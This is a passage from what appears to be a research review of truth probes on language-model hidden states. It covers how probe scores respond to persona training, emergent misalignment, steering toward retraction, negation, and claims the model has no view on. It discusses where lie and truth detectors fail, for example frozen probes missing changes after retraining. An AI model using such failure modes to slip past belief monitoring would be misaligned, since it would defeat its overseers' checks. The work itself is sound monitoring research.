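After persona finetuning, the model almost always identified itself as the character, but the falsehoods averaged 0.43, still below the midpoint. So the model could speak as Darwin while its hidden states for Darwin's mistakes barely changed, and it usually retracted those mistakes when challenged.

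The other two rises are harder to compare. The study describes 0.124 in one place as a rise and in another as the gap at layer 30 between falsehoods the persona believed and falsehoods it rejected. At layer 56, that gap was 0.201. For emergent misalignment, the behavioural percentages cover 13 categories of claim, including harmless ones. The model defended false claims at high rates in all of them, so the percentages partly reflect a general reluctance to back down.

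The rise of 0.28 is still notable because medical advice has nothing to do with the Holocaust. A general shift in the hidden states doesn't explain it, since scores for ordinary factual falsehoods rose by only 0.01. But some of the statements behind the 0.28 rise, such as one calling Hitler a visionary leader, express a judgment more than a fact, so their scores are weaker evidence about factual belief.

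### Modern truths that the persona would reject

The closest case to a correct claim getting a low score is a truth that the persona would reject. The researchers compared such truths with ones the persona would accept and found no significant difference at layer 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, whether they induced the persona through prompting, example facts about its life, or finetuning.

That is weak evidence that prompts do not change the scores of such truths, because the published comparison for prompts comes from layer 30 of this model. The researchers report that at layers 24 to 30, their plain-text probe separates true from false statements in chat format no better than chance, while at layer 56 it reaches an AUROC of 0.92.

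After Open Character Training, a refitted probe at layer 56 showed a drop of 0.146 for truths the persona would reject, relative to those it would accept. A frozen probe from the original model didn't show this drop. In Qwen 3 8B, both probes showed a small one, 0.036 for the refitted probe and 0.043 for the frozen one. The researchers didn't match the two sets of truths by topic, so some of the difference may come from topic.

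The Llama model's behaviour changed too. It denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, with an increase for all 15 personas. This supports the refitted probe's result, but the study describes the claims in this test as "modern-true" (facts unknown to the persona), not as the rejected truths that the probe scored. The character-trained models also run with the persona's system prompt, so some denials may be role-play.

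Even the refitted probe didn't show that the rejected truths now counted as false. Accepted truths averaged 0.86 after persona finetuning, so if the rejected truths started near that level, a drop of 0.146 would leave them at about 0.71, well above the midpoint. This result is much weaker than the swaps Slocum and colleagues found after training a model on synthetic documents.

### What a rotated truth direction does to a score

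The frozen and refitted probes can disagree because training changes the direction that separates true from false statements. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine between the original probe and the refitted ones averaged 0.82 after persona finetuning and 0.40 (an angle of about 66°) after Open Character Training.

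Suppose that true and false statements are on average 10 units apart along the original truth direction. Training then rotates the truth direction by 66° but keeps the averages 10 units apart along the new direction. Along the original direction, they are now about 10 × cos 66° ≈ 4 units apart. A rejected truth that moves 1.5 units toward "false" along the new direction moves about 0.6 units along the original one.

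| Probe | Calculation | Drop in scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted direction and scale | 1.5/10 | 0.15 |
| Frozen direction and scale | 0.6/10 | 0.06 |
| Frozen direction, with the scale measured again after training | 0.6/4 | 0.15 |

A frozen probe can therefore miss most of a real change, and measuring the scale again can recover it. This happened in Llama 3.3 70B at layer 56 for the falsehoods that the personas believed. The gap between these and the falsehoods the personas rejected was 0.04 on the frozen probe, 0.201 on the refitted probe, and 0.39 with the frozen direction and a new scale. A pure rotation would have made the last two gaps equal, so the actual change was more complicated. The researchers report this check for the falsehoods but not for the rejected truths, where it would matter most here.

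A refitted probe could respond to the persona's era instead of to truth. To test this, the researchers removed the direction that separates falsehoods the persona would accept from those it would reject. In Llama, 61% of the gap remained, so most of it wasn't just a difference in what the persona would endorse.

Rotation doesn't always make a frozen probe's readings smaller. After emergent misalignment, scores for the denial of historical atrocities rose by 0.48 on the frozen probe and 0.29 on the refitted one in Llama, and by 0.52 and 0.16 in Qwen 3 8B. A low cosine between the two probes' directions also doesn't show on its own that a model represents truth differently, because many directions can separate the same training statements in a space with thousands of dimensions. An experiment on a retrained model should report both probes and, for the frozen direction, both scales.

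### Why persuasive prompts reversed the probe and personas did not

Slocum and colleagues' persuasive system prompts often made a probe classify a falsehood as true and the competing fact as false. The persona prompts did not have this effect on average, even though both studies used Llama 3.3 70B. The difference could come from the prompts, the position of the claim in the chat, the layer probed, or the measure used.

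Slocum and colleagues chose each of their prompts to make one particular falsehood convincing. A persona prompt instead gives the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge. It contains no argument that light travels through an aether, so the model has to work out which false claims the character would accept. The chakra conversation also put specific false claims into the model's context, and it too reversed a probe. The content of the prompt is therefore likely part of the explanation.

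The effect of the claim's position is harder to assess and remains an open question. Slocum and colleagues put the claim in the model's own reply, while the persona study put it in the user's message. A model might treat its own statements as commitments and a user's as claims to evaluate. The persona study reports that scoring claims by Slocum and colleagues' method made no significant difference, but the appendix it cites for this describes a check on whether finetuning changes the probe's direction.

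The choice of layer seems less important. Slocum and colleagues used layer 35, and the persona study used layers 30 and 56. The problem with chat format makes layer 30 unreliable, but layer 56 also showed no reversal. In Gemma, the reversals appeared about a third of the way through the model and persisted in later layers, so the probe at layer 56 should have shown one too if Llama behaves the same way.

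The studies also used different measures. Slocum and colleagues counted swapped verdicts, while the persona study averaged scores over separate categories and didn't pair each old falsehood with the modern fact that replaced it. Some pairs could therefore have swapped verdicts without changing the averages much.

Where the probes read the hidden state may matter even more. Slocum and colleagues read it at an answer letter, and Lampinen and colleagues read it at a "Yes" or "No". At those positions, it may mainly reflect the model's choice of answer. The persona study read it at the end of a plain statement. The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of persuasive content and reading the hidden state at an answer. Applying both kinds of probe to the same claims, after a persuasive prompt and after a persona prompt, would separate the two effects.

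### Judging an answer against supplied text

Sometimes a detector should follow the prompt even when the model's stored knowledge disagrees. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model is supposed to answer from them. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) presents a detector for answers that go beyond those documents.

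Their detector is a small neural network, called a detection head, that reads each token's hidden state at a middle layer and estimates the probability that the documents don't support that token. Training an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged, but the researchers trained this head together with small matrices added to the model's weights. They minimized the sum of two losses, one for predicting the next token and one for detecting unsupported tokens.

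The training questions were about facts from Wikipedia whose references were dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the models that wrote the answers to have learned. About half of the prompts included the passage with the answer, and the rest contained only similar but irrelevant passages. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with the supplied passages and marked the unsupported parts. The labels therefore record whether the passages support an answer, not whether it is true.

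Ridder and colleagues then tested the detector on questions about popular subjects. They gave the model text that agreed with its stored knowledge, text that contradicted it, or no text. They assumed the model knew these subjects because popular Wikipedia articles cover them. The table compares the detector's AUROC with that of HallucinationProbes, an earlier detector trained mainly against models' stored knowledge, and MiniCheck-7B, a separate model that checks answers against documents without reading the first model's hidden states.

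| Detector | Text contradicts stored knowledge | Text agrees with stored knowledge | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 93.81% | 96.11% | 69.26% |
| HallucinationProbes | 85.13% | 97.35% | 72.29% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 95.41% | 98.14% | 68.49% |

RAGognizer lost 2.3 percentage points when the text contradicted the model's stored knowledge, while HallucinationProbes lost 12.2. So a detector on hidden states doesn't have to follow stored beliefs closely if it is trained to compare an answer with a source. MiniCheck-7B, which doesn't use hidden states, did slightly better still, so the task doesn't require access to them.

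The 93.81% measures faithfulness to the supplied text, not the text's accuracy. If a retrieved page wrongly stated that Marie Curie discovered krypton, a perfect faithfulness detector would accept "krypton" and flag the correct answer, "radium", as unsupported, even if the model's stored belief were correct.

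## Errors the model already holds, without any editing

Researchers use knowledge edits and persuasive prompts to create errors, but someone checking claims will usually run into mistakes that an ordinary model makes on its own. These are harder to study because researchers don't control where an error came from or how firmly the model holds it. Truth probes clearly miss many of these errors, but it is much less clear how they score a correct claim that an unedited model consistently rejects.

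### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own answers

SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe, was 83% accurate on Llama 2-7b, but many of the false statements in that test were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues replaced them with falsehoods that were plausible to the model, as measured by perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. For each true statement, they considered only false versions with less than 1.1 times its perplexity, and picked mostly from those with the lowest.

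At layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, SAPLMA's accuracy on the new statements was 74% after training on the original data and 77% after training on the new data. With the new training data, accuracy ranged from 63% for animals to 93% for cities. The false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so the probe can't have been measuring only how probable a sentence is.

However, Servedio and colleagues also dropped every fact whose true statement didn't rank in the most plausible tenth of the candidates, assuming that the model didn't know it. If the model had learned a wrong atomic number for an element, the correct statement would tend to rank low and that fact would be dropped too, so the new test probably contains few conflict cases.

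A second test used answers the models had written themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model the same trivia questions ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept only questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. SAPLMA, trained and tested on these answers, averaged only 59% accuracy for Llama 2-7b and 58% for OPT-6.7b at the best layers. Choosing a better threshold didn't help.

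A model that answers a question correctly half the time has no stable belief about it, so a probe that follows beliefs would be expected to have low accuracy on that question. A probe with independent access to the facts would have been less likely to fail. These questions still aren't conflict cases, where belief and fact disagree, because the model doesn't consistently hold the wrong answer.

### Scores that predict retraction better than correctness

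A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it can say, when asked directly, that she was born elsewhere. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied when a model takes back such an answer immediately, without prompting from the user. They call this retraction.

The researchers asked the model to name either a person with a given profession and birthplace or a child of a celebrity's parent. They placed an answer in the model's reply and let the model continue writing. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", contradicted it. They kept a right answer only if the model answered all the separate questions correctly. The model's stored knowledge therefore agreed with the facts throughout the test.

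Yang and Jia trained a linear probe for each layer on 2,400 question-and-answer pairs from three public datasets. Half the answers were right, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong ones. They then applied the probes to hidden states taken after the answers in their own test. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B, the probe scores were better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct.

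The probe's scores began to predict retraction in the middle layers. In the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, they predicted it moderately well in layers 29 to 35. Three measures of the 8B model's uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533 (0.5 is chance), so the probe wasn't just detecting uncertainty.

Yang and Jia next tested whether changing a hidden state along this direction changes what the model does. For each layer, they computed the difference of means v between right and wrong answers in the probe's training data. They then replaced the hidden state h at the answer's last token with

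h′ = h + αv or h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. They did this in a range of layers, for example layers 6 to 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives results for the questions about professions and birthplaces. The last column is calculated from the published figures and the even split between right and wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers retracted, no change | Wrong answers retracted, moved toward "true" | Wrong answers retracted, moved toward "false" | Right answers retracted, moved toward "false" |
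|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 0.7% | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 1.3% | 84% | 82% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13% | 0.2% | 76% | 70% |

So the direction affects the model's behaviour, which meets the standard Herrmann and Levinstein call "use". But moving the hidden state toward "false" made the models retract right answers almost as often as wrong ones, so the direction controls whether a model keeps or retracts its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

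Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing. With its hidden states unchanged, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after the answer in 74% of cases. This fell to 0.2% when Yang and Jia moved the hidden state toward "false", and the model went on to mention details such as the person's birthplace. Adding the word "is" after the answer, with no other change, raised the share of wrong answers that the model retracted from 26% to 57%. A failure to retract is therefore only weak evidence that the model believed its answer.

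### A momentary judgment or a feature of the training data

These results complicate the claim that probes track stored beliefs. The models' stored knowledge contradicted every wrong answer in the test, yet the probes often failed to tell the wrong answers from the right ones. Yang and Jia conclude that a probe detects a momentary belief that the model forms while answering, and that this belief can differ from the answer the model would give to a separate question.

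The probe's training data may also be part of the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers in that data, and many of them were probably answers the tested model would not have given. The probe could have learned partly to recognize answers the model would give, which would not help it in a test where the wrong answers came from the model itself. But this doesn't easily explain why the probe's scores predicted retraction, so Yang and Jia's account still seems better.

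The hidden states contained more information about correctness than these probes found. In a separate experiment, Yang and Jia trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's own right and wrong answers, and it classified new answers of the same kind with 82% accuracy. Some of the right answers in their datasets came from an answer key instead of the model, which may have made the classification easier. They also finetuned the models to label their answers as correct or incorrect, and the original probes' scores then matched the facts better, even without refitting.

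The experiment doesn't show how the probes would score a plain statement such as "Hillary Clinton was born in New York City". The model's knowledge of her birthplace might have more influence on the hidden state when a question hasn't just led it to her name. Scoring the same claim both as an answer and as a plain statement would show whether the mismatch comes from answering a question.

### Errors that draw on knowledge of the subject

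Some wrong answers are guesses, while others come from something the model has learned about the subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of error unassociated and the second associated. In their examples, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland, while a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is misapplying a real association between him and the city.

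To sort errors into these two kinds, they had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, and completed the other 3,506 prompts correctly.

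Cheang and colleagues trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors each time. The table shows how well the detectors separated errors from correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
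| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The hidden-state probe separated associated errors poorly from correct answers, even though it was trained on 1,000 labelled examples of these errors. A probe trained only on ordinary true and false statements wouldn't have this advantage. At a threshold of 0.5, detection caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and flagged 7.5% of correct answers.

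The hidden states follow the same pattern. At layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, those for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one another. The average was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, and these two groups overlapped. This makes sense if knowledge of a particular person moves each hidden state in its own direction, while guesses stay close to a common pattern set by the prompt.

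Associated errors are more common for well-known people. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For those with the most page views, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors, which probes miss, therefore made up about 1% of all errors for obscure people and 29% for well-known people. A probe could do well on a test full of obscure names and still miss many of the errors that users see.

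Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The results fit this conclusion, but two features of the experiment limit what it shows about checking claims. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of an unfinished prompt, so it predicts whether the coming answer will be right instead of scoring a finished claim. Also, a single wrong completion doesn't establish a stored belief, even if the completion depends heavily on the person's name.

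The experiment also doesn't test the correct answers to questions the model got wrong. If a probe responds to how well a claim fits the model's strongest association with the subject, it might score the correct answer lower than the wrong one. Testing this plausible prediction would require scoring both answers as finished claims.

### Early probes that were more accurate than the model's answers

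Some probes classify answers correctly on questions the model gets wrong, which seems to suggest that they can track facts independently of the model's beliefs. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this in two models that are now very old, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, by comparing the models' preferences between two answers with those of linear probes trained on the same kind of question.

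| Test | GPT-J asked directly | Probe on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false statements) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probes were more accurate than the model on all three tests, but seldom because they were confidently right where the model was confidently wrong. In most disagreements, the probe or the model was unsure. The probes' probabilities also matched their accuracy better than the model's did, so the probes were less often overconfident. CREAK was the only test with many confident disagreements in the probe's favour, and the probe also made many errors on it.

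The probes had also been trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu, Casper and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore come from training on the task rather than from detecting facts that the model can't express.

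### Right answers that a model never gives

A more recent experiment provides better evidence that probes can recover unspoken knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how well different scores rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they define

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

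K depends on how the answers are scored. Some methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The other method uses a linear probe on the hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with the probe than with any output-based method.

They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because prompting Llama to judge answers directly worked fairly well.

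One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465, "Volvo" at 0.080, and the four wrong answers between 0.002 and 0.065. Both right answers scored higher than all four wrong ones, so K was 1 (8 of 8 pairs).

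All six scores are still below 0.5, so a claim checker using that usual boundary would have classified the correct answer as false, although the probe ranked the answers perfectly. Gemma also didn't firmly reject the correct answer. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was right, it gave "True" a probability of 0.98, the same as for the wrong answer "BMW Group".

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In roughly one in six of these (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. This is good evidence that a model can have learned more than its answers show.

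The probe's preference for Volvo Buses doesn't show that it has access to facts the model lacks. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the probe's training data and trained it mostly on questions that the model answered correctly. The probe could learn from those questions how a right answer looks in the hidden states, but not who makes the Volvo B58. That knowledge had to come from the model's weights. If they contained only the association with BMW, the probe would have had no basis for preferring Volvo Buses, except perhaps a clue in the question's wording.

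Even with the reference answer among the candidates, the probe's top-scoring answer was correct for only 32% of the questions, compared with 21% for the model's usual answers. For the other 68%, the probe scored a wrong answer above every right one. Many of these errors probably reflect ignorance rather than false belief, because a model can give 1,000 wrong answers without believing any of them.

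This ranking test comes closest to measuring how a probe treats correct claims that an unedited model doesn't believe. For a more direct test, researchers could use its data to select questions to which a model nearly always gives the same wrong answer and for which it also rejects the right one when shown it. The probe's scores on those right answers would be evidence about mistaken beliefs, because the selection would remove most cases where the model is merely ignorant or knows the right answer but doesn't give it.

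### Common misconceptions

Misconceptions seem a natural source of cases where a model's beliefs conflict with the facts, because a model may learn a popular myth from its training text. A short search found no experiment that first showed that an unedited model consistently held a misconception and then reported a truth probe's score for the correct claim. The existing results are indirect, and some appear to favour probes.

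*DePass* (2025) trained logistic regression probes on every layer of several Llama and Qwen models, using statements from CounterFact and from TruthfulQA, which includes questions about common misconceptions. In the middle and late layers, the probes often classified more than 90% of held-out statements from these datasets correctly. If the models believed many of the myths, a probe that followed their beliefs should have been less accurate. But the models may have known that most of the myths were false, in which case their beliefs matched the facts.

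The wording of the statements could also have helped the probes. The correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, such as "Ostriches don't bury their heads in sand." *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such surface clues from truthfulness tests, and its instructions for writing new false answers include repeated warnings that denying a myth usually produces a true statement. A probe trained on data with this pattern could learn that denials tend to be true and then classify other myths correctly, whatever the model believed. The probe that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA was much less accurate on other datasets, which fits this explanation.

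Servedio and colleagues also tested SAPLMA on the models' own answers to TruthfulQA questions, and its accuracy was about as low as on trivia. They again kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. This filter excludes any myth that the model repeats every time, which is the kind of error that would test whether a probe follows beliefs.

A high score for a myth would also be ambiguous, because myths tend to sound plausible. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared falsehoods that people believed in earlier eras with falsehoods that people of the time rejected. It found that the direction separating the two groups was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the probe was probably not just measuring whether people once accepted a claim. It could still respond to plausibility in some other way.

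### Facts that changed after training

When a fact changes after a model's training ends, the model's belief can clearly conflict with the truth. For example, the model may still consistently name a company's previous chief executive. A probe that tracks the model's beliefs should then give a low score to the correct claim about the successor, but no direct test of this turned up in the search either.

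*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a related problem with 3,511 queries about 1,334 people, organizations and other entities. It compares each model's answer with a timeline and records whether the answer names the current holder of a position, a past holder or nobody on the timeline. It then trains a linear "drift probe" on the model's hidden states to detect signs of outdated knowledge, which is a different task from a truth probe's.

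Since the model has no record of the change, a drift probe has to rely on indirect signs, such as which kinds of position change holders often, and may also use the year in the query. The paper restricts its controlled tests to years after the model's cutoff and calls the results without this restriction inflated. Even an accurate drift probe could only warn that an answer may be out of date, not identify the successor.

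The post-cutoff events that Slocum and colleagues studied are a weaker example because the unedited model had no firm belief about them. Changes of office would be a better test. Researchers could first confirm that the model still consistently names the previous officeholder, then score the claim about the new one.

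## Other reasons a probe may score a correct claim as false

If a model consistently names a company's previous chief executive, its outdated belief is the obvious explanation for a low score on the claim about the successor. But a correct claim can also get a low score when the model doesn't believe the opposite. The claim may contain a "not", take several steps to work out, concern something the model knows nothing about, or just be an unusual thing to write. The probe may also have learned to track something other than truth. (Text placed before a claim can lower its score too, as *Truth-value judgment in language models* found.)

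### Negated claims

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can score true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the SAPLMA probe on LLaMA-30B and tested it on scientific facts and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

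| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with the original facts and negated company statements in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The first set of probes was wrong more often than right on the negated facts. Extra training data raised accuracy only slightly above chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, which failed in a different way. At the last layer, their probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated statements 0.035, although about half of each group were true. Most correct negated claims therefore scored very low just because they contained "not".

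Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They approximate a statement's hidden state as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

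For affirmative statements, the difference of means is w = 2(t_G + t_P). A true negated statement lies at t_G − t_P from its topic average, so its w·h differs from the average by

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative, and the probe ranks true negated statements below false ones. If t_P and t_G are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

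Which direction is longer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. At layer 12, each direction explained about a third of the variation related to truth. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

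Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, a closely related model. Poulis and colleagues therefore suggest that the pair of directions reflects a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed way that models represent truth.

A fairly simple remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. When Bürger and colleagues did this, ordinary logistic regression reached 94.6% accuracy on new topics. Their own method also learns a polarity direction, so that the boundary between true and false can differ for affirmative and negated statements. It did about equally well on new topics, at 93.9%, but was more accurate than logistic regression on 104 role-play replies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote, at 93.8% against 79%.

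Negation is therefore a weak explanation for a modern probe's errors, but it still needs checking. If the model believes a claim is false, the probe should give the claim's negation a high score. Low scores for both suggest that the wording is a problem or that the model has no view.

### Claims that take several steps to judge

A model may know all the facts a claim depends on but not combine them in a way a probe can detect. Poulis and colleagues tested this with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Judging this true statement takes the same knowledge as judging statements about single cities, plus counting.

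At layer 25, a probe trained on simple city statements worked well on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and", but much less well on counts over five cities. A probe trained on harder statements, which counted over lists of two cities, still had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained information about which counts were right that the probe trained on lists of two mostly didn't detect.

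Arithmetic was harder still. The probes could separate right from wrong answers to calculations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but a probe trained on calculations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on those with three. The wrong answers were within 10 of the right ones, so a rough estimate wouldn't have been enough to reject them.

These results can't show whether the models themselves could judge the harder claims, because Poulis and colleagues didn't examine their answers. Longer lists also make the sentences longer, which may affect the probe separately from the counting. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and much larger ones may handle more steps.

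Breaking a claim into parts is a good way to test for this problem. If "Munich is in Germany" and "Dortmund is in Germany" score high, similar statements about the other three cities score low, and the counting claim still scores low, the model probably doesn't hold a mistaken belief about any of the cities. Scoring the claim at several layers also helps, since the truth signal for arithmetic appeared in later layers than the one for simple facts.

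Asking the model to judge a claim can also change the probe's result. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on the hidden states. For simple facts, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to those from bare statements in many layers. Probes trained on bare statements were much less accurate on the new prompts at some layers. However, the instruction also made probes trained on arithmetic transfer better to simple facts. A probe's training statements and the claims it checks should have the same format.

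### Claims on which the model has no view

A two-way probe has no "unknown" category, so it may score a correct claim as false when the model has no information about it. The probe computes w·h + b and classifies the claim by which side of the boundary the result falls on. Its training includes only statements labelled true or false, so nothing in it makes unfamiliar claims score near 0.5.

The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests why a probe might tend to score unfamiliar claims as false. In that model, a matching subject and attribute cancel. Suppose an unfamiliar subject subtracts itself but has no memorized attribute to add, while the attribute still adds its usual subject and subtracts itself. Three pieces of size ½ remain, so the squared length is 2 + 3 × ¼ = 2.75. The probe reads 1/√2.75, or about 0.60. This is below the boundary of 0.65, so the probe classifies the claim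 as false, although the model has stored nothing that contradicts it. Large models don't seem to rely on this mechanism, but the example shows how a missing association can lead to the same classification as a mismatch.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* argues that probes need a third class for this reason. It calls a claim true for a model if the model's knowledge gives the claim enough support, false if it gives the negation enough support, and "neither" if neither has enough support. Without a third class, human labels are an especially poor stand-in for a model's knowledge. If a model has learned nothing about Bissau, labelling "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false trains the probe to put an unknown claim in the same class as claims that are false for the model.

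To create claims that no model could know, the researchers invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Their probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), uses the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement instead of only the last. Training takes three steps:

1. A classifier learns from whole statements which tokens best distinguish one class from the other two.
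2. The researchers label the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only where the claim is completed, as at "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
3. A second classifier trains on these individual tokens.

They repeat this for "true", "false" and "neither", and convert the three resulting scores z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_true) + exp(z_false) + exp(z_neither)).

For example, scores of −1 for true, −0.5 for false and 2 for neither give probabilities of 4%, 7% and 88%. With only the first two scores, the same formula would give 38% for true and 62% for false. A two-way probe would score the claim as probably false, even though the three-way probe assigns low probabilities to both true and false.

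Finally, the researchers use conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set thresholds so that the set of possible labels contains the right one at a chosen rate. A set with more than one label indicates uncertainty. They also apply this method to two-way probes, counting a statement as "neither" unless the set contains exactly one of "true" and "false".

Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, the two-way probes still often confidently classified the invented claims as true or false. The three-way probes did substantially better, and sAwMIL transferred best to new subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so weak support for a claim doesn't necessarily mean strong support for its negation.

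The experiment is good evidence that two-way probes handle invented entities badly, but weaker evidence about how they handle real discoveries. A probe could recognize "neither" statements partly by their strange names, whereas a new finding about aspirin would contain only familiar words. The paper's criticism also applies in part to its own labels. "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labeled "true" because a medical database lists it, but a small model may never have learned about PR-104. The paper suggests using facts from after a model's training as more natural examples.

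A simple way to check whether a model is unfamiliar with a claim is to use the probe to score several alternatives about the same subject. If the model believes one of the alternatives instead, that one should get a high score. If the correct claim and all the alternatives get similarly low scores, the model probably has no belief about which is true.

### Improbable sentences and unpopular truths

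True statements are often more probable in ordinary text than false ones, so a probe could learn to measure how expected a sentence is. Such a probe could give a correct but surprising claim a low score. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that in natural text, truth is mixed up with style, topic and how often something appears.

Perplexity is a common measure of how unexpected a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)),

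where n is the number of tokens. Suppose a ten-token claim begins with the name of an obscure asteroid, to which the model gives a probability of 0.0001. This token alone adds 9.2/10 = 0.92 to the average in the exponent, so it multiplies the perplexity by e^0.92, or about 2.5. But the name comes before the sentence has made any claim about the asteroid. Much of a sentence's perplexity can therefore have nothing to do with whether the model believes it.

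Several results suggest that perplexity doesn't fully explain how ordinary truth probes score statements. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked on negated statements where the false version tended to be more probable, and SAPLMA still worked fairly well on false statements that Servedio and colleagues chose for their low perplexity.

von Klinski and colleagues tested likelihood more directly on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded false answers and the answers were accordingly wrong. This made a false answer to the next question more probable than the true one. A probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words, with their negations, still ranked the true answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.982. Two probes trained on contrasting honest and dishonest instructions reached only 0.399 and 0.588. Likelihood is therefore a serious problem for some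 lie detectors but apparently not for this truth probe.

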